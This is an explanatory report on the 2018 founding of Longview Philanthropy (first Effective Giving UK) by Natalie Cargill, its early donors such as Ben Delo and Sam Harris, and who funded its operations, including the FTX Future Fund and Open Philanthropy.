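# The founding of Longview Philanthropy in 2018 and its early funding

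## How and why Natalie Cargill set up Longview in 2018

Longview Philanthropy advises very rich people on how to give money away, with the aim of protecting the long-term future. Natalie Cargill, a former barrister, founded it in London in 2018 under the name Effective Giving UK.

Longview's outlook comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. In practice this has often meant comparing charities that work with the very poor. Cheney (2018), in *Can this movement get more donors to maximize their impact?*, described the charity evaluator GiveWell's yearly list of top charities, which featured deworming treatments, insecticide-treated bed nets and direct cash transfers. Cheney also observed that the movement still appealed to a fairly narrow group, though some members were trying to change that.

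Some effective altruists support longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders, argued in 2019 that civilisation might last for millions of years and that almost everyone who will ever live is still to come, yet nearly all research and policy advice deals with the near term. If those future people count as much as we do, a disaster that stopped them from ever living would be about the worst thing that could happen. This is why longtermists are interested in existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and runaway AI.

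A donor adviser helps a rich person decide which organisations to fund. Large foundations have staff to find and check projects, but someone who has just made a fortune usually doesn't. The adviser does that work for them, and the donor makes the final decision.

### From the bar to Effective Giving UK

Cargill took a double first at Oxford, practised at Serjeants' Inn Chambers in London and worked with the United Nations Human Rights Council, according to Longview Philanthropy's short official biography, *Natalie Cargill*, which gives no dates. The founding year is easier to confirm because Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency billionaire and the first known client, told the journalist Marc Gunther in 2019 that he and Cargill had been working together "for over a year" (*Meet Ben Delo, the billionaire philanthropist*). Effective Giving was therefore operating by about the middle of 2018.

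Gunther described Effective Giving as a nonprofit consultancy led by Cargill "along with" Liv Boeree, a champion poker player and an advocate of effective altruism. Longview now names Cargill alone as founder. The two accounts don't really conflict, since Boeree could have helped to lead the organisation without having founded it. Prism the Gift Fund (2019), a British charity that helps donors to give, had also already billed Cargill as "Founder of Effective Giving UK" for a panel that April. It is unknown how long Boeree stayed, or whether her role involved daily work or mostly introductions.

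The date of the name change is also missing. *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (Karnofsky, 2019), which the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy published on 7 November 2019, still used the name Effective Giving UK. Open Philanthropy later added an undated footnote about the new name. Other organisations were using the name Longview Philanthropy by September 2022, so the change came between those two dates, probably in the earlier part of that period. A separate donor adviser in Amsterdam has a similar name, Effective Giving, as Leo notes in *Effective Giving (organization)*. It is unclear whether the two were ever connected.

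Cargill no longer appears to run Longview. An earlier version of Longview Philanthropy's *Natalie Cargill* page listed Cargill as "Founder & President" and described individual work with philanthropists. In November 2026, the organisation's *About* page listed Cargill only as founder, with Simran Dhaliwal as CEO and Katie Hearsum as president.

### The legal entities

Nobody seems to have published the name of the legal body behind Effective Giving UK in 2018, and no company or charity registration under that name has come to light. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an Oxford charity that housed several of the movement's projects, was probably not that body. *CEA's 2019 Annual Review* lists two projects on effective giving: the community of people who had pledged 10% of their income through Giving What We Can, and a set of donation funds called EA Funds. CEA's *Trustees' Report and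 Financial Statements* (2021) lists dozens of separate funds for the years to June 2020 and June 2021, and neither Effective Giving UK nor Longview is among them. A minor sum could be included in the small line for "other restricted funds", but an organisation with its own staff would probably have had its own line.

Longview joined Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) in January 2022, according to the charity's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2022), which calls Longview a joint project of the charity and its American sister. The report describes Longview's work only for the six months to June 2022. It also uses the same wording for Longview as for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had just left the University of Oxford. Both details suggest that Longview had operated elsewhere for more than three years before joining.

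The charity Longview joined was still legally called the Centre for Effective Altruism at the time. It became Effective Ventures Foundation on 17 August 2022 and added "(UK)" to its name on 10 February 2023. Giving What We Can's *Announcement* (2022) explained that the charity changed its name because it now supported a growing number of projects, including Longview, and the Centre was only one of them.

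Longview must have left Effective Ventures after September 2022, but the month isn't public. Companies House's *Filing history for LONGVIEW INC. LTD (14444004)* records the incorporation of a new British company on 26 October 2022. This was some weeks before the FTX Foundation, one of Effective Ventures' larger funders, filed for bankruptcy, and before the Charity Commission opened an inquiry into Effective Ventures that December. It's unclear what Longview planned to do with the company at the time. Cargill and Dhaliwal were both directors by September 2023. The company filed micro-company accounts for 2023, which suggests that little of Longview's money went through it at that stage. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced, in *EV updates*, that it would turn all its projects into independent organisations.

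According to Longview Philanthropy's *Organizational Structure*, the name now covers an American public charity, Longview Philanthropy USA Inc., and its subsidiary, the British company from 2022. Longview's *Contact* page instead describes the two as "separate entities that collaborate closely". A subsidiary is legally a separate entity, so the descriptions could both be true, but they give different impressions of who controls the British company. The *Contact* page's description may simply be older.

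### Cargill's reasons

Cargill is not known to have written anything in 2018 or 2019 that explains the decision to leave the law. The fullest account comes from a May 2024 interview, which TED listed as part of a special season on "Infectious Generosity". Founders tend to tell tidier stories in hindsight, and the setting was friendly, so the account is best read as how Cargill saw the decision in 2024.

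According to the passages Buteau has collected, Cargill had wanted to advance the rights of women and girls but came to feel that "I wasn't really moving the needle". Cargill then discovered that some ways of helping "really, really work better than others". Cargill also noticed a group of people who wanted to give away large sums and do it well, but were "overwhelmed about where to start".

If the best projects do many times more good than ordinary ones, then moving a large gift from an ordinary project to an excellent one could achieve more than a career of direct work. This is a reason to start an advisory firm only if someone can tell in advance which projects are excellent and donors are willing to listen. Effective altruists are fairly confident that they can identify excellent projects where charities have run trials, but it is much less obvious that anyone can do so for work on risks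 that have never come about.

To choose among causes, Cargill looks for problems that are "some combination of really large in scale, solvable and neglected". Effective altruists often write this test as a product:

*good done per extra pound = (good done by solving 1% of the problem) × (share of the problem solved by a 1% rise in funding) × (percentage rise in funding that a pound buys)*

The three factors are scale, solvability and neglect. Neglect matters more than people tend to expect. A gift of £1 million raises funding by 10% in a field that spends £10 million a year, but by only 0.1% in one that spends £1 billion. If the two problems are equally large and equally solvable, the gift does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field. But a field may be small because nobody knows what to do with more money, in which case solvability is close to zero and the advantage disappears.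 Cargill's phrase "some combination" leaves room for judgement in such cases.

The test favours the far future only if the first factor includes future people, because the scale of human extinction then exceeds that of everything else. Early on, Cargill seems to have worked with donors of several kinds. In undated comments on an online forum from the Effective Giving period, Cargill explained that the organisation used research by Open Philanthropy and Animal Charity Evaluators when advising some donors. Cargill also shortlisted grants for the EA Animal Welfare Fund, separately from Effective Giving. This work suggests that Cargill's interests extended beyond extinction.

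### How the advisory service works

Longview's main service is for people who plan to give on a large scale, and it is free to them because other donors cover Longview's costs. The most complete description is *Longview Philanthropy*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The entry dates from after the founding years, but it fits what is known of them quite well.

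Longview starts by helping donors learn, through expert talks, residential events and introductions to specialists on particular problems. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) reported that in the first half of 2022, Longview arranged calls with experts and held a multi-day event.

Next, Longview's staff work out with the donor which problems to concentrate on and draw up a plan for the giving. Then they recommend grants. They look for projects with funding gaps that other funders have missed, and they try to make each gift achieve more by attracting matching donations or providing the first money for something new. Each recommendation is a short analysis of the project and what the money would do.

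Longview does due diligence before a grant is paid, which in grantmaking generally means checking that an organisation is sound, can lawfully accept the gift and can use it. Afterwards Longview assesses what the grant achieved and reports back. In forum comments, Cargill expected to follow up on the animal welfare grants "informally within 6 months or so", which suggests that this last step could be light in the early days.

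Donors can also skip most of this and take single recommendations or pay into funds that Longview manages. Some of these funds are open to anybody, while others are private and provide fuller reporting.

The first of these steps probably matters most, because it can change what the donor wants. Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, credited Effective Giving with helping Delo "to identify the long-term future as his top philanthropic priority". Cargill would presumably say that this was the purpose of the advice, since the donors didn't know where to start. But it also means that the adviser's own view of what matters has a large effect on where the money goes, which makes the objections to that view more pressing.

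### Objections to longtermist giving

The oldest objection is that people are suffering now. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything nearly as important, it is wrong not to. Pummer, in *Risky Giving*, retells Singer's example of a passer-by who could save a child from drowning in a shallow pond but would ruin their clothes. A donor with a billion pounds could help a great many children who are alive now, in cheap ways that have been carefully trialled. Cargill's own evidence strengthens the objection. In the 2024 interview, Cargill said of cash transfers to the poor that "this just works", and cited over 300 studies. No comparable body of evidence exists for preventing an AI catastrophe. And on many views, someone who is never born because humanity dies out is not a victim of anything.

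Longtermists answer that a life matters equally whenever it is lived, and that future people have no vote and no money, so hardly anybody acts for them. They don't regard the underlying philosophy as settled. *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019), written for an Oxford centre, lists as a research topic the "sign of the value of the continued existence of humanity", that is, whether humanity's survival is good or bad on balance. In 2024 Cargill avoided the question, replying that preparing for pandemics and reducing risks from AI help people today and also "preserve option value for future generations", meaning that they keep later choices open. The reply is good but incomplete. A pandemic would kill people who are alive now, but that doesn't show that a pound spent this way does more for the living than a pound spent on bed nets,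 which a donor who cares only about the living would need to know.

Other critics accept that future people count but object to gambling on a small chance of helping them. If a grant has one chance in a million of preventing extinction, and a trillion people would live if humanity survived, the grant saves a million lives on average. By that measure, it is a thousand times better than a grant of the same size that would certainly save a thousand people. But the probability and the future population are both guesses. If the probability were a thousand times smaller, the two grants would be equal, and a larger future population would put the gamble ahead again. Nobody can observe an extinction that was prevented, so no result could correct the guesses. Gunther included the reasoning behind such gambles among the "questionable beliefs" on which Delo's giving seemed to rest.

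Philosophers close to the movement took the problem seriously at the time. In May 2019 the Global Priorities Institute (2019) hosted a lecture on how risk and uncertainty, and aversion to each, should affect charitable giving. Someone averse to uncertainty prefers known odds to unknown ones and will lean towards the bed nets. Risk aversion means giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, which include extinction, so it could favour either grant.

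The usual defence is that philanthropy is well suited to funding long shots. Cargill has called it funding "that can do things that markets aren't gonna do", and Gunther, who allowed that Delo might be wasting his money, made a similar point about donors' freedom to back unpopular causes. Cargill also agreed, in the forum comments, that the animal welfare grants were "hits based", meaning that the funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few great successes. This approach is sensible when the successes are visible, because the funder can learn from them. With existential risk, the funder has to judge by intermediate signs, such as a new law or an established field of research, and trust that these lower the danger. The defence is much stronger if a grant's chance of success is one in a hundred than if it is one in a million, and longtermists need to argue for the better odds case by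 case.

Another problem is that a few rich people, whom nobody elected, choose which dangers deserve attention and which experts get salaries. When they fund policy work on AI or nuclear weapons, they gain some influence over decisions that belong to the public. A free adviser adds to that influence by making their money more effective and bringing them together with one another and with experts at private events. The complaint is about power without accountability, so good intentions do little to answer it, and it would hold even if every grant were wise.

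Cargill has said that philanthropy "shouldn't be a vehicle to distract from your terrible business practices", and that donors should concentrate on the people they mean to help rather than on themselves. Cargill also said that "we don't get to be the tyrants" who dictate how the future should go, or who recklessly endanger it. Preventing a catastrophe preserves option value, since it leaves later generations free to choose for themselves in a way that imposing a donor's idea of a good society would not. But donors place these limits on themselves. The people they mean to help can't remove a donor who ignores these limits, and if longtermists are right, most of those people haven't been born.

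## The first donors and where their money went

Ben Delo is the best documented of Effective Giving's early clients, because he announced his plans publicly and journalists wrote about them. When Gunther corresponded with him in 2019, Delo was 35 and Britain's youngest self-made billionaire. He had studied mathematics and computer science at Oxford and worked as a software engineer at IBM and JP Morgan before co-founding BitMEX, an exchange where people trade contracts tied to cryptocurrency prices.

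### Delo's introduction and pledge

According to Gunther, Delo met MacAskill through a childhood friend, and MacAskill introduced him to Effective Giving. A few months later, Karnofsky called Effective Giving Delo's "first point of contact in the effective altruism community". Taken literally, this contradicts Gunther's account, because MacAskill helped to found that community, but Karnofsky may have meant the first organisation Delo dealt with. Gunther's account is probably the better guide to who reached Delo first, because it is more specific and Gunther had just been in touch with him.

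By June 2019 Delo had been working with Effective Giving for over a year and had just joined the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away at least half their wealth. In *Pledge letter*, dated 15 April, Delo (2019) promised to fund work that would "safeguard future generations", and named nuclear weapons, extreme climate change, artificial intelligence and synthetic biology as dangers. He also wanted to help civilisation coordinate and make better decisions, and to pay for research into which problems matter most. He credited MacAskill and the effective altruism movement with inspiring his approach. He didn't mention Effective Giving, but this proves little, since few people would thank a consultant in such a letter.

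The Giving Pledge announced Delo and 18 other new signatories on 28 May. More than 200 people had signed by then, and Delo was the first to focus his pledge exclusively on the long-term future, according to May's *Britain's youngest self-made billionaire joins the Giving Pledge* (2019). Delo also joined Giving What We Can, though its 10% pledge added little to his promise to give away most of his fortune.

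### The gifts reported by mid-2019

Delo's known gifts covered most of the dangers in his letter. He gave to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research centre that works on designing safe AI systems. He funded a pandemic prevention project run jointly by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He also supported a project on how people understand the potential effects of nuclear weapons at Decision Research, a nonprofit founded by the psychologist Paul Slovic.

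Two other commitments went to the movement's own institutions. In 2018 Delo provided seed money for the Forethought Foundation, which MacAskill had founded to promote academic research on how to influence the long-term future. After meeting Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Delo also agreed to fund 80,000 Hours, which helps people choose careers that address the world's most pressing problems.

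Neither Gunther nor May gave an amount for any of these gifts. The amounts are most likely to be in the recipients' own accounts. The only sum Gunther reported was £5 million to endow two teaching fellowships at Worcester College, Delo's old college at Oxford. Delo made that gift in autumn 2018, after some months of contact with Effective Giving. It didn't go to a longtermist cause, although his adviser was longtermist. He may have decided on it before the advice began, or he may have wanted to thank his college.

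The longtermist gifts are hard to trace to Effective Giving's advice. Karnofsky wrote that Effective Giving "works to source and evaluate high-impact giving opportunities for Ben and others", so Cargill's team may well have recommended several of the gifts. But neither Karnofsky nor the two journalists linked the advice to a particular gift, and in two cases Delo had direct contact with the recipient. He knew MacAskill before the Forethought Foundation existed for him to fund, or at least before he had an adviser to recommend it. He also met Wiblin, although Effective Giving could have arranged that meeting.

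The people involved in the Forethought gift were also closely connected. MacAskill introduced Delo to the adviser, and Delo then helped to start MacAskill's foundation. There is no sign that anyone hid this from Delo, and he may have thought the foundation was the best use of his money. But an adviser that meets clients through a movement's leaders is in an awkward position when one of those leaders needs funding, because a frank negative assessment could lose it future introductions.

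### The partnership with Open Philanthropy

In November 2019 Karnofsky announced that Delo would give money to Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, starting at around $5 million a year. Open Philanthropy would decide how to spend the money within its grantmaking for the long-term future, which included AI, pandemics and other global catastrophic risks, as well as much of its support for effective altruism. Karnofsky credited Effective Giving with having "initiated and helped to establish" the arrangement.

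Effective Giving had done well to secure the partnership. Open Philanthropy had rarely formed such close partnerships with anyone except Moskovitz and Tuna, and Karnofsky wrote that finding more was not a major priority. The plan also made sense for Delo, a busy donor without staff, because he would benefit from Open Philanthropy's research without having to pay for his own.

It is less clear that the plan would have helped neglected projects. Karnofsky's three examples of grants in this area were to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Future of Humanity Institute, and Delo had already supported work at all three. Much of his early giving therefore went to groups that the field's largest funder already backed, and the partnership would have tied him more closely to that funder's judgement. An adviser hoping to find gaps that others have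 missed would need to send some money elsewhere, and the Decision Research project may have been an example.

In an update to the announcement, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy had dropped the plan after US authorities charged Delo, and had "never received any funding" from him. Prosecutors indicted Delo more than ten months after the announcement, when the first year's contribution was still unpaid.

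According to the update, Open Philanthropy had told a few grantees, before learning of the charges, that the partnership was paying for part of their grants. Moskovitz and Tuna covered the full cost instead, so those projects got their money without Delo. His contribution could still have done some good by leaving Moskovitz and Tuna with more to spend on other things, but that benefit would have depended on how they spent it.

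### The charges and the pardon

Federal prosecutors indicted Delo and three other BitMEX executives on 21 September 2020, according to the law firm Willkie's *BitMEX executive sentenced to 30 months' probation for AML violation* (2022). The charge concerned the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires financial firms to run anti-money-laundering programmes that include checking customers' identities.

Delo pleaded guilty in February 2022 to one count of wilfully failing to set up an anti-money-laundering programme. In *Founders Of Cryptocurrency Exchange Plead Guilty To Bank Secrecy Act Violations*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, called BitMEX "in effect a money laundering platform". BitMEX had claimed not to serve Americans, but it had thousands of American customers and filed no reports of suspicious activity between 2014 and September 2020. Prosecutors also said that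 Delo let one American customer keep trading because the customer was "famous in Bitcoin", and changed the customer's recorded country to hide it.

The offence carried up to five years in prison. On 15 June 2022 the court sentenced Delo to 30 months' probation. His plea agreement included a $10 million criminal fine, and in a civil case brought by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, a court ordered each of the three co-founders to pay $10 million (Willkie, 2022). These were probably the same $10 million, because the Wall Street Journal's *BitMEX Co-Founder Sentenced to Probation on U.S. Compliance Charge* (2022) describes a single penalty of that size, which Delo paid under a deal with both the prosecutors and the commission.

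President Donald Trump pardoned Delo on 27 March 2025, along with the other three executives and the company behind BitMEX, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Clemency Grants by President Donald J. Trump (2025-Present)*. Delo has called the conviction a "non-crime" (Geoghegan, 2026, *Reform's £4m donor "thumbed his nose at the law", US prosecutors said*). Plaintiffs in a class action filed in New York in July 2026 accuse the exchange of trading against its customers and name Delo as a defendant. BitMEX's chief executive has called the claims "spurious".

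The offence lasted from at least September 2015 until the indictment, a period that includes all of Delo's reported work with Effective Giving. Advisers usually check the organisations that receive a gift, but this case shows why they also need to check its source. A charity that has spent tainted money may face demands to return it, and one that has only been promised the money may have to cut its plans. There is no record of what Effective Giving knew about BitMEX's compliance in 2018 and 2019.

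### Delo's later giving

Delo resumed large-scale giving in 2026, and the gifts that made the news had little to do with existential risk. In February he gave £25 million to the Sheila Coates Foundation, a charity for autistic young people he set up in 2020, according to Civil Society's *Cryptocurrency tycoon gives £25m to his autism charity* (2026). The next month he committed £20 million to the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, half of it as matched funding, according to Civil Society's *Crypto tycoon commits £20m to another charity after recent large donation* (2026). By October he had also given £44 million to Reform UK, Nigel Farage's political party, according to Geoghegan's *Reform mega-donor Ben Delo named in Bitcoin "theft" lawsuit* (2026).

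Together these come to £89 million, far more than the $5 million a year that Delo once planned to give Open Philanthropy. Judging by his publicised giving, the long-term future no longer seems to be his top priority, though he may be funding longtermist work privately, and he promised in his pledge letter to stay "curious and open minded" about causes. If Effective Giving changed his mind in 2018, the change may not have lasted.

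### Sam Harris and the Waking Up Foundation

Sam Harris, an American neuroscientist and author, hosts the podcast *Making Sense* and runs the meditation app Waking Up. Conversations with MacAskill on the podcast led Harris to take the Giving What We Can pledge, according to EA Forum's *Sam Harris*. Harris told listeners about the pledge in 2020 and said he had also joined Founders Pledge, a similar scheme for entrepreneurs (*Sam Harris and Will MacAskill podcast transcript*). Waking Up now gives away at least 10% of its profits.

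Summify's *Constructing Minds*, an automated summary of an April 2021 episode, lists a Longview adviser who was helping the new Waking Up Foundation. Summify's entry on Cargill identifies her as that adviser. The foundation was about to make two grants for pandemic preparedness, one to speed up vaccine technology and the other to improve data on infectious diseases. Automated summaries can garble details, but this one is consistent with what is known of Longview's service, including that it was free. The summary does not establish that Cargill chose the two grants.

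The timing suggests that Longview could have influenced the Waking Up Foundation from the start, as Grantable's *Waking up Foundation* lists tax filings only from 2021 onwards. The foundation was later also due to contribute to Longview's nuclear weapons policy fund, according to Summify's *Waking Up Foundation*.

Longview did not make all of Harris's giving decisions. GrantExec's *Waking Up Foundation* lists $50,000 each for Sightsavers, a charity that works on sight loss, and the Clean Air Task Force, a climate group. Waking Up's *100 Days of Giving* describes a campaign in which randomly chosen users of the app each directed $10,000 to one of ten charities, for a total of $1 million. At least four organisations, including Longview, had vetted charities on the list, so Longview's share of the credit for the $1 million is uncertain.

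### Other possible clients

Longview Philanthropy says it introduced three donors to the Giving Pledge who then signed it, but doesn't name them. Delo is an obvious candidate because he signed while Effective Giving was advising him, though MacAskill or someone else could have suggested it. The pledge is a weak measure of longtermist funding because signatories can give to any charitable cause and have the rest of their lives to do so.

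Longview's advisory board includes two wealthy people, Louis Salkind, president of the Bright Horizon Foundation, and Luke Ding, a former senior partner at the fund manager Brevan Howard. Taryn Jensen, who manages relationships at the Giving Pledge, also sits on the board. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Luke Ding*, Ding has supported work on global health, factory farming, future generations and "philanthropy infrastructure". That last category could include donor advisers, but Longview does not describe either Ding or Salkind as a client or a funder, and they may only give advice.

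### Did the advice bring in new money?

An adviser can take credit only for what would not have happened otherwise. For a neglected cause, the sum is roughly:

*new money = (what the donor gives with advice) − (what the donor would have given anyway) − (what other funders withdraw in response)*

Suppose an advised donor gives £5 million to pandemic research. If the donor would have given £3 million anyway after a conversation with MacAskill, and another funder moves £1 million elsewhere because the field now has enough, the advice has increased the field's funding by £1 million. The £1 million that the other funder moved still does some good elsewhere.

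The evidence that Effective Giving made a difference comes mostly from Karnofsky, who credited it with helping Delo decide to focus on the long-term future. Someone interested in effective altruism might still give to bed nets or put off giving for decades, so an adviser could make a big difference even to a donor whom MacAskill had already met. Wiblin expected Delo's support to let some projects grow "more quickly than we otherwise could", which suggests that at least some of the money would not have just replaced other funding. But neither man was well placed to be critical, since Karnofsky was announcing a partnership that Effective Giving had arranged and Wiblin was about to receive a grant.

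However, MacAskill seems to have reached both Delo and Harris before Cargill advised them. Two clients are too few to show how Longview usually found donors, and these two are the most likely to have left a public record. Still, they fit the view that Longview began by serving people the movement had already persuaded. The partnership, the arrangement most clearly due to Effective Giving, brought in nothing.

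Dependence on a few volatile fortunes is a separate problem, because even new money can disappear. Delo's case is the clearest example among clients. According to the EA Forum, Longview itself had received $15 million from the FTX Future Fund by July 2022, a few months before FTX collapsed. An adviser with a handful of very rich clients can lose much of its influence when one of them gets into trouble. But one success could outweigh many failures, so the risk is a reason to seek more clients, not necessarily to avoid volatile ones.

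The movement's leaders probably deserve most of the credit for finding these two donors, but the effect of Longview's advice on their giving is uncertain. Giving What We Can has assessed Longview only as a grantmaker, so its recommendation of Longview's fund doesn't show whether that advice made a difference.

Dated records from the first meetings would help most, especially notes of what Delo and Harris planned to give before they received advice. Longview could also publish, without naming clients, how each client found Longview and which grants it proposed to them. Recipients could say whether they had other funders ready. Comparing Longview's clients with rich people who had met MacAskill but never had an adviser would also help. If the two groups gave similar amounts to similar causes, the advice probably added little. If Longview's clients gave much more to projects that had no other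 funder, and kept doing so for years, that would be strong evidence that the money was new.

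## Who paid for Longview's own staff and costs

Longview doesn't charge its clients, so somebody else has to pay its staff. Many descriptions of its funding make it unclear who does, because they mix three kinds of money. Operating funding pays for Longview's own staff, events and research. Regranting money is given to Longview to pass on to projects it chooses. Advised giving goes from a donor to another organisation on Longview's advice, and may never enter Longview's bank account.

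Suppose one donor gives £10 million to a university on Longview's advice, another gives Longview £2 million to regrant, and a third gives it £500,000 towards salaries. Longview has then influenced £12 million of giving and received £2.5 million, but its own budget is £500,000. Counting the full £2.5 million as running costs would overstate them fivefold.

Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund is an example of money for regranting. Anyone can give to it, and Longview's grantmakers choose the recipients and can respond to urgent opportunities "within days", according to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

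### The missing funders of 2018 to 2021

No source names the people who paid Effective Giving UK's costs in 2018 and 2019. Delo was its best-known client, but his gifts to charities aren't evidence that he also paid its staff. A single very rich donor could have covered all the costs of such a small team.

The Centre for Effective Altruism probably didn't pay for Longview's staff and costs. Its accounts list no fund for Longview in the two years to June 2021, including in the opening balances on 1 July 2019, though a fund that opened and emptied before then wouldn't appear. A fund with a similar name, Effective Fundraising, held £85,511 on that date, but the charity described the fund's purpose as helping small organisations to grow, so the resemblance is probably a coincidence.

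The Centre for Effective Altruism also named the institutions it gave grants of about £25,000 or more in the years ending June 2020 and June 2021. Neither Effective Giving UK nor Longview is among them. The Centre's American sister organisation kept separate accounts until July 2021 and could have contributed, but there is no sign that it did.

### The first six months at Effective Ventures

Longview's finances are visible only after January 2022, when it joined the charity that became Effective Ventures. According to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022*, Longview's fund started at zero, received £12,460,615 and spent £6,893,875, which left £5,566,740 at the end of June. Of the charity's restricted funds (money held for particular purposes), only those for EA Funds and the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a conference venue, received more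 that year.

These sums mix operating funding with regranting money, so they don't show what Longview cost to run. They include spending by the American sister charity, which gave more detail in a tax filing, Effective Ventures' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. Longview spent about $5.6 million through the American charity in six months, and about $5.3 million of that was probably grants. The only other grant total in the filing that could be Longview's is $920,866, which would leave $4.7 million of other spending, when the American charity's salaries for the whole year came to $2.4 million.

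At about $1.33 to the pound, $5.3 million is £4 million. Subtracting that from the £6.9 million leaves £2.9 million as a rough ceiling for Longview's running costs, since the remainder also includes any grants it made through the British charity. The running costs were probably well below the ceiling, because Effective Ventures' staff costs for all its projects on both sides of the Atlantic came to only £5.7 million that year. Effective Ventures listed the larger grants by recipient but not by project, so the estimate can't be much more precise.

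### The FTX Future Fund's $15 million

A $15 million grant from the Future Fund may explain most of Longview's £12.5 million income in those six months. The Future Fund was the longtermist grant programme of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It made the grant in early 2022 for Longview to regrant, so the money shouldn't be counted as funding for Longview's staff. At the same exchange rate, $15 million is about £11.3 million. If all of it arrived by June, it made up about nine-tenths of Longview's income for the period, and everyone else together gave a little over £1 million.

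Effective Ventures' accounts disclose only £1,478,708 in donations from the FTX Foundation in the year to June 2022, which seems to contradict this. But that figure seems to cover only the British charity, and the Future Fund may have paid the American one, used another legal entity, or paid in stages.

FTX filed for bankruptcy that November. The managers of a bankrupt company's estate can often demand the return of gifts the company made shortly before the bankruptcy, to help repay creditors. Effective Ventures warned in its accounts that it might face such claims, but didn't estimate their size. Its trustees also reported that the affected projects had raised money elsewhere and cut their planned spending where necessary, but didn't name the projects.

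In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that its British and American charities would settle with the FTX estate for about $26.8 million, the amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. If Longview's full $15 million went through them that year, it made up more than half of the total. There is no public breakdown of which projects' funds paid for the settlement, so it's unclear how much Longview itself gave up. It is also unclear how much of the grant Longview had passed on by November 2022, or whether any organisations lost money it had promised them.

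Losing regranting money leaves grantmakers with less to grant but does not directly threaten salaries, so it would have hurt the projects Longview hoped to support before Longview itself.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy is the only funder of Longview's operating costs whose contributions are public in any detail. The table covers all ten entries for Longview in Open Philanthropy's grants database. I grouped some of them by purpose.

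| Purpose | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security grantmaking | $500,000 | April 2022 |
| General support, four grants | $4,020,258 | Total updated in August 2024 |
| Education on effective giving, two grants | $595,426 | Unknown |
| General support | $15,961,273 | October 2024 |
| AI policy development at the OECD | $770,076 | Unknown |
| Two events on far-UVC, a germ-killing light | $225,000 | One in 2023 |
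| Work by Richard Chappell and Kacper Kowalczyk | $122,057 | Unknown |
| Early work on a film project | $57,500 | Unknown |

General support makes up 90% of the $22.3 million total. According to Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking* (2022), the nuclear grant supported Carl Robichaud's grantmaking for two years. At $250,000 a year, it more likely paid for his time and research than for a large pool of grant money. Some of the smaller sums fit neither category well, because Open Philanthropy gave them for a particular person or project and Longview may have done little more than pass them on.

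Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support* lists operational costs as the purpose of the four grants. An earlier version listed three grants totaling about $3,286,363, so the fourth added roughly $734,000. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — Effective Giving Information Sharing* describes the two education grants as funding free research and teaching for philanthropists and the public.

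The October 2024 grant was nearly four times as large as the four earlier general grants combined. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)* (2024) first gave the amount as $15,162,840 and mentioned earlier support in December 2023, probably one of those four grants. Open Philanthropy later listed $15,961,273, about 5% more, without explaining the change. It also didn't publish how many years the grant covers, so the grant alone doesn't show Longview's annual budget. It would come to about $8 million a year over two years, or about $4 million a year over four.

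No later grant is known, but this list dates from before Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so it may be missing newer ones.

Open Philanthropy probably wasn't paying Longview's general costs in the early years. In July 2022 the EA Forum entry on Longview listed $500,000 in support from Open Philanthropy, the same amount as the nuclear grant, so the other grants were probably made, or at least published, later.

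### The other named supporters

The EA Forum entry now names six supporters of Longview's operations: Open Philanthropy, Martin Crowley, Tom Crowley, Likith Govindaiah, Justin Rockefeller and Rafael Albert. It also mentions "several private philanthropists and foundations". This list first appeared in a rewrite of the entry made after July 2022 and no later than January 2025. Of the six, earlier versions had named only Open Philanthropy, as the source of the $500,000.

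These dates show only when someone added the names, so any of the five individuals could have backed Effective Giving UK in 2018 or started giving six years later. The entry omits how much they gave and whether they are also clients.

Longview Philanthropy's *Organisational Structure* also lists Rockefeller as one of three board members of its American charity. This gives a funder a second way to influence the organisation, though donors often sit on charity boards and Rockefeller may be a useful critic of Longview's work.

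### Does free advice make Longview independent?

The main argument for letting donors pay Longview's costs is that the alternatives have drawbacks. An adviser who earned a percentage of each gift would gain by persuading clients to give more and sooner, even when waiting would be better. A commission from the recipients would be worse, since the adviser would profit by recommending whoever paid. Hourly fees avoid both problems, but they could put off people who haven't yet decided whether to give, and those may be the people an adviser can influence most. Longview can tell a client to fund nothing this year without losing any income from that client.

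But Longview has to satisfy the funders who cover its costs. If they judge it by how much money it moves, it still has a reason to push clients towards large gifts. Because the advice is free, Longview also can't see whether clients would pay to come back, which would be some evidence that they value the service. It can continue for as long as its funders like it.

The other worry is that Open Philanthropy is a much larger funder of Longview than any other whose gifts are known. Open Philanthropy will have turned down some of the best projects for Longview's clients, and recommending one means telling a client that Longview's own funder made a mistake. Longview might also hesitate to criticise an organisation that Open Philanthropy supports.

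Open Philanthropy's funding could matter even without any interference, because it is more likely to fund an adviser that already agrees with it about which problems are important. A client might then think Longview's advice is more independent of Open Philanthropy's views than it is. The plan for Delo to give money to Open Philanthropy fits this explanation. Effective Giving arranged it in 2019, more than two years before Open Philanthropy's first known grant to Longview, so the two organisations probably agreed before the funding began.

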